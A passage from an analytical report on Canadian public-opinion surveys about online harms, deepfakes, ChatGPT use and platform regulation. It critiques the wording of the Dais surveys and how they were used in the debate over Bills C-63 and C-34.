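Participants in the autumn study also reported seeing more ordinary false news. In that study, 67 percent said that at least a few times a month they saw false news that they believed at first, compared with 38 percent in the April 2024 wave. The gap in reported deepfake exposure therefore seems to come from who the participants were and how the study questioned them, rather than from a surge in deepfakes. The 30 percent figure is the better estimate for the country as a whole, and the claim that exposure doubled should be dropped.

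### ChatGPT use and trust in OpenAI

The share of Canadians who use ChatGPT at least a few times a year rose from 24 percent in April 2024 to 34 percent in January 2025, and daily use rose from 4 to 7 percent. Daily use was 17 percent among people under 30, 11 percent among those aged 30 to 44, 3 percent among those aged 45 to 59, and 1 percent among those over 60. "Daily" is slightly misleading, because the 2024 answer options jumped from "a few times a week" to "a few times a day", with no option for once a day.

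Few people report high trust in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, partly because some are unfamiliar with it. In 2024, nearly a third of respondents didn't know whether they trusted it.

In 2024, people who got news from ChatGPT averaged 3.82 correct answers out of 8 on the misinformation index, compared with 5.36 for the whole sample. This was the lowest score for any named news source, just below Telegram at 3.85. ChatGPT users were near the bottom again in 2025, although OpenAI had by then given the basic version access to up-to-date information.

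The Dais warns that its data can't show whether ChatGPT causes the low scores or whether people who already tend to believe misinformation are more likely to use it. Age and how "don't know" answers were scored may also contribute to the low scores, as they may for other news sources. Respondents could choose several sources, so the ChatGPT score covers people who may also get news elsewhere.

### Where do AI use and deepfake exposure stand now?

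The best recent comparison is *Trends in Internet Use and Attitudes* (2026) from CIRA, which manages Canada's .ca internet domain. CIRA surveyed 2,000 adult internet users through an online panel in March and April 2026, and had asked comparable questions in the two previous years.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dais: sees deepfakes at least a few times a year | 60% | 67% | – |
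| CIRA: encountered deepfakes in the past year | 20% | 34% | 53% |
| The Dais: uses ChatGPT at least a few times a year | 24% | 34% | – |
| CIRA: used a generative AI tool in the past year | 16% | 33% | 46% |

The Dais and CIRA surveys both show deepfake exposure rising, but their estimates of its level differ widely. In 2024 the Dais figure was three times CIRA's. The form of the question probably explains much of the gap. The Dais gives respondents a range of frequencies to choose from, which may make some exposure seem normal. CIRA asks whether people have encountered any deepfakes "as far as you know", and lets them answer "maybe" or "don't know". Forty percent chose one of those answers in 2024, and 27 percent did in 2026. A figure such as "two-thirds of Canadians have seen a deepfake" therefore depends heavily on how the pollster asked.

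CIRA also reworded both questions in 2026. The deepfake question now replaces the word "deepfake" with "AI-generated fake content", which people may understand more broadly. That change could explain some of the jump from 34 to 53 percent, although exposure had already risen by 14 points under the old wording. The question on AI use now names Claude as well as ChatGPT and describes more uses, which may have prompted a few more people to say yes.

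Even so, AI use has clearly grown since the last Dais wave. In 2026, 30 percent of AI users, or about one in seven internet users, told CIRA they used it at least sometimes to summarise news. About half of AI users said they always or often checked its answers against another source, including 19 percent who said they always did. Using AI for news is now much more common than it was in January 2025, when the Dais surveyed Canadians about ChatGPT and news.

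### What don't the Dais surveys ask about AI?

The Dais surveys cover AI mainly as a source of harmful content. The 2024 questionnaire also asked about use of Microsoft Copilot and support for labelling deepfakes, and it asked a third of the sample whether they had ever talked to an AI while believing it was a person. The survey listed only two AI tools, ChatGPT and Copilot, so it did not measure AI use as a whole.

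The questionnaire had no questions about whether advanced AI might escape human control, whether AI will take people's jobs, or how worried people are about AI in general. It covered the Online Harms Act but not the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a federal bill to regulate AI systems that was also before Parliament at the time. The Dais reports no questions on any of these subjects in its 2025 results.

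In CIRA's 2026 survey, 56 percent of internet users said they were concerned about the development of generative AI. CIRA asked this group to select their reasons from a list, and 72 percent chose fake images and videos, the most common answer. The share choosing job losses rose from 43 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026, and 33 percent chose AI's potential to "outmatch human intelligence". Among everyone surveyed in 2026, about 31 percent were worried about jobs and 18 percent about AI surpassing people.

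## How strong is support for regulation, and how are the results used?

When respondents have to choose between a statement for regulation and one against it, about two-thirds choose regulation. Support for particular rules is usually higher, but the questions about those rules don't mention any drawbacks.

The Dais puts the choice to people in three pairs of statements, shortened here. The figures are from Lockhart and colleagues.

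| For regulation | Against regulation | Chose regulation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing hate speech, harassment and false information matters more than free expression | Protecting free expression matters more than regulating speech online | 68% |
| Government should require platforms to act responsibly and reduce harmful content | Government should have no role in intervening in platforms | 68% |
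| Deliberate false information threatens democracy, and government needs to address it | Government cannot decide what is true, and should have no role | 64% |

In 2024, between 64 and 68 percent of respondents chose regulation in each of the three pairs, but fewer (46 percent) chose it in all three. Another 15 percent never chose it, and 39 percent gave mixed answers. If people's answers to the three pairs were unrelated, about 30 percent (0.68 × 0.68 × 0.64) would have chosen regulation every time, and 4 percent would never have chosen it. Many people therefore seem to have a general view about regulating platforms. In 2025, about half of respondents consistently favoured regulation.

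The wording makes regulation fairly easy to choose. The alternative to government intervention is no role for government, so anyone who wants even one modest rule has to pick intervention. On false information, a person could easily believe both that it threatens democracy and that governments shouldn't decide what is true. The pair about free expression doesn't mention government or law, so it mainly measures people's values, not their support for a bill. The questions also have no "don't know" option, so some of the two-thirds may not have a firm view.

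The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. In 2024, respondents reached these pairs after questions about the false news, hate speech and deepfakes they had seen, and after one that began by mentioning concerns about "a rise in harmful content". This could have made them think more about the harms than about the risks of regulation.

### Why do lists of rules get more support?

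In 2024, each of the twelve proposed rules for platforms had at least 80 percent support and no more than 5 percent opposition. Ninety-two percent wanted to require platforms to remove child sexual abuse material and report it to the police, 88 percent to remove intimate images posted without consent, and 87 percent to remove accounts that impersonate others.

Respondents have little reason to say no to these rules, because each one describes something good a platform would do without mentioning what might go wrong. The hate speech item, for example, covers quickly removing posts that deliberately promote hatred. It doesn't mention that a platform might remove lawful posts by mistake, or who would decide which posts qualify.

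At least 80 percent supported the hate speech rule, yet 32 percent said that free expression mattered more than regulating speech. If the people who rated the rule were typical of the sample, at least 12 percent must have given both answers. These answers can be consistent, because someone can value free expression and still think that hate propaganda, which is already a crime in Canada, falls outside it. But we can't infer from the high support for removal how people would judge a rule that also removed some lawful posts.

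Public support for a rule doesn't show that the rule works. At least 80 percent of respondents wanted platforms to label deepfakes, including 64 percent who strongly supported it, but a later experiment by the Dais found that small labels on AI-generated posts have little effect.

In the 2025 Dais survey, the measure with the least support, at 65 percent, would let the government order platforms to act during a crisis, including by blocking or promoting specific content. This measure was not on the 2024 list, so the drop in the lowest figure from 80 to 65 percent doesn't mean that support fell. Unlike most of the other measures, it gives a power to the government rather than a duty to platforms, which may be why its support is close to the level in the forced-choice questions.

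### Who do people blame, and who should fix the problem?

Canadians mostly blame users for the rise in harmful content but expect platforms to deal with it.

| 2025 | Most responsible for the rise | Most responsible for fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| People who use platforms | 43% | 14% |
| Platforms | 20% | 47% |
| Government or political leaders | 11% | 21% |

The 2024 results were similar, with 46 percent blaming users and 49 percent expecting platforms to fix the problem. Only a fifth of people give government the main responsibility, but this is compatible with two-thirds wanting it to intervene, since people may want governments to make platforms fix the problem.

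Four in ten respondents in 2025 had blocked, reported or flagged an account for being fake or automated. Among people who had blocked, reported or flagged someone, 37 percent rated the action effective, 29 percent rated it ineffective, and the rest were in between. Most therefore did not rate it effective, but these figures don't support the claim in the Dais's introduction that most people find the platforms' tools ineffective.

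### The Online Harms Act and a TikTok ban

The federal government tabled the Online Harms Act (Bill C-63) in February 2024. The bill covered seven categories of illegal content, and it would have placed duties on social media platforms and created a regulator to enforce them. Lockhart and colleagues asked half of their sample about the bill two months later.

Only 9 percent were clearly familiar with the bill. The researchers asked the 471 people out of 1,273 (37 percent) with at least some familiarity whether they supported it, and 61 percent did, while 20 percent were opposed. The report calls this group "at least vaguely familiar", but the questionnaire says "somewhat familiar", which implies more familiarity. So only about 23 percent of the full sample both knew something about the bill and supported it (0.61 × 0.37). The survey doesn't show what the others would have thought if they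 had known more.

The question also began by saying that "the Trudeau government" had tabled the bill. Naming a government encourages people to answer according to how they feel about that government, which could have raised support among Liberals and lowered it among Conservatives. The net effect is unknown because nobody saw a version without the name.

The other half of the sample saw three options for challenging platforms' decisions and could select as many as they liked. A Digital Safety Commissioner who could audit platforms and order them to remove illegal content was the most popular, at 51 percent. Support for individual removal rules was much higher, even though a regulator would have to enforce them. Part of the gap probably comes from the format, since people can skip options on a checklist but have to rate each item on a scale.

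The TikTok results show how much the answer options can affect measured support for a ban. In 2024, 33 percent wanted to ban TikTok completely and another 24 percent wanted to ban it only for minors, for a total of 57 percent. In 2025, the Dais asked whether people supported or opposed a ban, and 52 percent supported one, 19 percent opposed it, and 29 percent were neutral or didn't know.

The 52 percent support for a ban in 2025 can't be directly compared with either 2024 figure, 57 or 33 percent, because people who wanted a ban only for minors had their own option in 2024 but had to choose another answer in 2025. The age gap is more informative because it appears within a single wave. In 2025, 67 percent of people over 60 supported a ban, compared with 32 percent of those under 30.

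### Has support for regulation grown?

In the two latest reports, answers to the forced-choice questions have changed little. Lockhart and colleagues describe no significant change since 2021 in the body of the 2024 report, and the Dais describes the answers as steady since 2022, at between 64 and 70 percent, in the 2025 report. Yet Lockhart and colleagues say in their 2024 summary that support for government action has increased, and the Dais says at the top of the 2025 report that "more Canadians support government intervention".

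Support for making platforms act responsibly rose from 67 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025. The 2-point rise is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Support for government action on false information fell from 66 percent in 2022 to 64 percent in 2024.

In 2024, strong support rose by 4 points each for safety measures for children (to 68 percent), the removal of bots (to 68 percent) and labels on deepfakes (to 64 percent). Much of this increase seems to have come from people who already somewhat supported the rules. Each rise is at most about 2.5 standard errors, and the researchers highlighted these three as the most notable changes on a list of twelve, where one or two sizeable changes could appear by chance. The Dais also describes support for specific rules in 2025 as "consistent or growing". Overall, support for regulation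 seems to have been high and stable, with some existing supporters of certain rules becoming more enthusiastic.

### What happened to Bill C-63, and what is Bill C-34?

Bill C-63 lapsed in January 2025 when the government prorogued Parliament, which ends a session and any bills that have not yet become law.

Its successor is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the federal government introduced on 10 June 2026. CIPPIC (2026), an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, divides it into five parts:

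- a minimum age of 16 for accounts on social media services that the government designates, with mandatory age checks
- duties on platforms to deal with online harms
- age checks on sites that host pornography
- rules for AI chatbots
- a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada.

According to *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, platforms would have 24 hours to take down child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Penalties could reach the greater of $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, with higher fines for some offences.

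The bill is before the House of Commons heritage committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (5 December 2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

### How has the Dais used the results?

For several years, the Dais has used the surveys to argue for a law. In October 2023, its researcher Viet Vu presented results at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. The session record, *Canada’s Approach to Regulating Online Safety* (IGF, 2023), describes a detailed discussion of how the difference between who people blame and who they expect to act could inform policy.

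The Dais advocated more directly after Bill C-63 lapsed. In April 2025, it and more than 45 civil society organisations published an open letter asking federal party leaders to commit to online safety legislation. The Dais released its sixth survey report in May and promoted it in a newsletter that described Canadians as "hungry for the government to take action".

The Dais's *Calls for Government Action Grow as Online Harms Rise*, a commentary from the same year, urged Prime Minister Mark Carney's government to strengthen and pass the lapsed bill. It argued that the government had a "clear mandate", citing the 69 percent who wanted government to make platforms act responsibly. "Clear mandate" is too strong, because the result shows that most people prefer some intervention to none, but it isn't evidence of support for a particular bill. The commentary also says that respondents wanted the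 *federal* government to act, whereas the statement in the 2024 questionnaire just says "government".

The results reached Parliament on 8 December 2025, when André Côté, the Dais's interim executive director, testified to the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage about social media and young people. According to the transcript, *Evidence* (2025), he told MPs that seven in ten Canadians support intervention even with "some trade-offs", and that support for specific measures is nearly universal. His description of the first result left out the alternative offered to respondents, which was no government role at all. He did point out that the survey covers only people aged 16 and over, which matters for the committee's study of children.

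Côté asked for a new bill with an independent regulator, stronger protections for young people and rules for AI chatbots. Six months later, Bill C-34 included versions of all three. There isn't good evidence that this was due to the survey. Bill C-63 already included a regulator, and CIPPIC notes that many of the new bill's measures resemble earlier Canadian bills or foreign laws. Openparliament.ca records that the committee's chair presented its report on the study on 16 June, too late to shape the bill as introduced. Federal money helped pay for most of the surveys, but that doesn't show that ministers acted on the results.

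The federal government makes a similar claim in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, writing that Canadians "increasingly expect stronger public oversight" of major online services. Responses to the Dais's forced-choice questions don't show such an increase, at least up to the 2025 wave.

### What do critics of Bill C-34 object to?

Much of the criticism concerns age checks. To keep people under 16 off social media, a service has to establish the age of all its users. The Justice Centre (2026), a legal group that campaigns for civil liberties, argues that this would violate the privacy of millions of adults. In LeBrun (2026), *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users*, advocacy groups warn of "significant harms" to vulnerable communities.

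Supporters reply that the intrusion would be small and worth it. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to confirm most adults' ages from their search and posting history, so that mainly people close to 16 would need photo ID or a face scan. Tiana Sharifi, who runs an organisation that works to prevent child sexual exploitation, told the heritage committee in 2025 that technology companies already have this information, and that showing a passport photo is justified if it protects a child. But a company that has a user's posts doesn't necessarily have their passport, and collecting identity documents creates a new target for theft.

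The timing makes the problem worse, because a platform could earn an exemption from the age limit by satisfying the regulator with a safety plan, but the regulator does not exist yet. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, law professor Geist (2026) argues that millions of people would have to verify their age before any service could be exempt. Geist quotes a Conservative MP who cited the government's estimate that getting the regulator working would take 12 to 18 months or more. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary suggested a fairly simple fix to the committee, delaying the age limit until the regulator can assess the plans.

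The free expression objections are partly about the age limit itself. MediaPolicy.ca says a blanket ban could fail a challenge under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and cites France, where a court blocked a ban for under-15s in August 2026.

Conservatives also want the bill to use the stricter criminal definition of hate speech, which requires hatred to be "intense and extreme". The government replies that the bill isn't a criminal law and sends nobody to jail. The bill requires platforms to address hate speech in their safety plans, for instance by no longer recommending it, but doesn't require them to remove it. Taylor Owen of McGill University asked Conservative MPs whether anyone has a Charter right to receive amplified information. This is a good answer to the claim that the bill bans speech, but it doesn't fully deal with the worry that platforms facing large fines will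 remove lawful posts to be safe.

Other critics think the bill is too weak. In October, Griffin (2026) reported in *‘Waiting too long’* that young people were among those asking the government to strengthen it.

The Dais surveys can't settle these disputes. None of the three forced choices mentions privacy, and the 2024 questionnaire had no question about age checks. Respondents supported a requirement to remove hate speech quickly, which is stricter than what Bill C-34 contains.

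### What do newer polls find?

The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Survey on Canadians' Preference for Social Media Age Verification Policies* covers some of what the Dais left out. The Observatory surveyed 1,306 Canadians in May 2026, shortly before the government introduced the bill.

| Measure to protect children online | Support |
|---|---|
| Rules requiring age-appropriate design | 84% |
| Stronger legal liability for platforms | 82% |
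| Ban on under-age users | 76% |
| Independent regulator with power to fine | 72% |
| Limits on personalised feeds | 58% |
| Limits on features that maximise time on the app | 57% |

A temporary suspension of children's access, until a platform can show that its product is safe, also had 76 percent support. Since the permanent and temporary bans were equally popular, many people probably support restrictions in general without strongly preferring one version. Respondents agreed much less on how to check ages. They were split among the methods, and one in five was unsure, but they leaned towards a government-run check that returns only a pass or a fail.

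A poll that asks only whether age checks are a good idea can hide that uncertainty. In *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*, Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,454 people and found 74 to 80 percent support for a set of safeguards on young people's use of chatbots, including age verification. Sixty-nine percent wanted stricter rules for how chatbots interact with young people, while 6 percent wanted looser ones. In the Observatory's poll, 83 percent wanted the same or similar rules for chatbots as for social media.

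People assign blame differently for chatbots than for social media. Lavigne and colleagues found that 56 percent held AI companies primarily responsible when chatbots harm young people, while 9 percent blamed the young people. The Dais found that users got most of the blame for harm on social media. The questions differ, but the contrast makes sense because users write most of the harmful posts on social media, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product.

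These polls aren't independent of the campaign for regulation. McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published both, and worked with the Dais in 2025 on a workshop to plan the next stage of online safety policy. This is a reason to look for polls from organisations with other views, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

OpenMedia, a digital rights group that is critical of the bill's age checks, ran its own survey in summer 2026. Cha reports in *OpenMedia Digital Safety Survey Findings* that more than 2,500 people took part and wanted more accountability from platforms and stronger privacy protections. But Fung's *Have your say on digital safety* was an open invitation to respond, so participants chose themselves and many probably already agreed with OpenMedia. Even with a large sample, the results describe OpenMedia's community and aren't representative of Canadians.

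OpenMedia's *Digital Safety Survey 2026* (2026) still raises a fair objection to the Dais's method, in a key finding headed "A false choice between safety and rights". The Dais makes people choose between reducing harm and protecting free expression. Someone might reasonably want a law that does both, such as one that regulates how platforms recommend posts but not the posts themselves, and would have no good answer to give.
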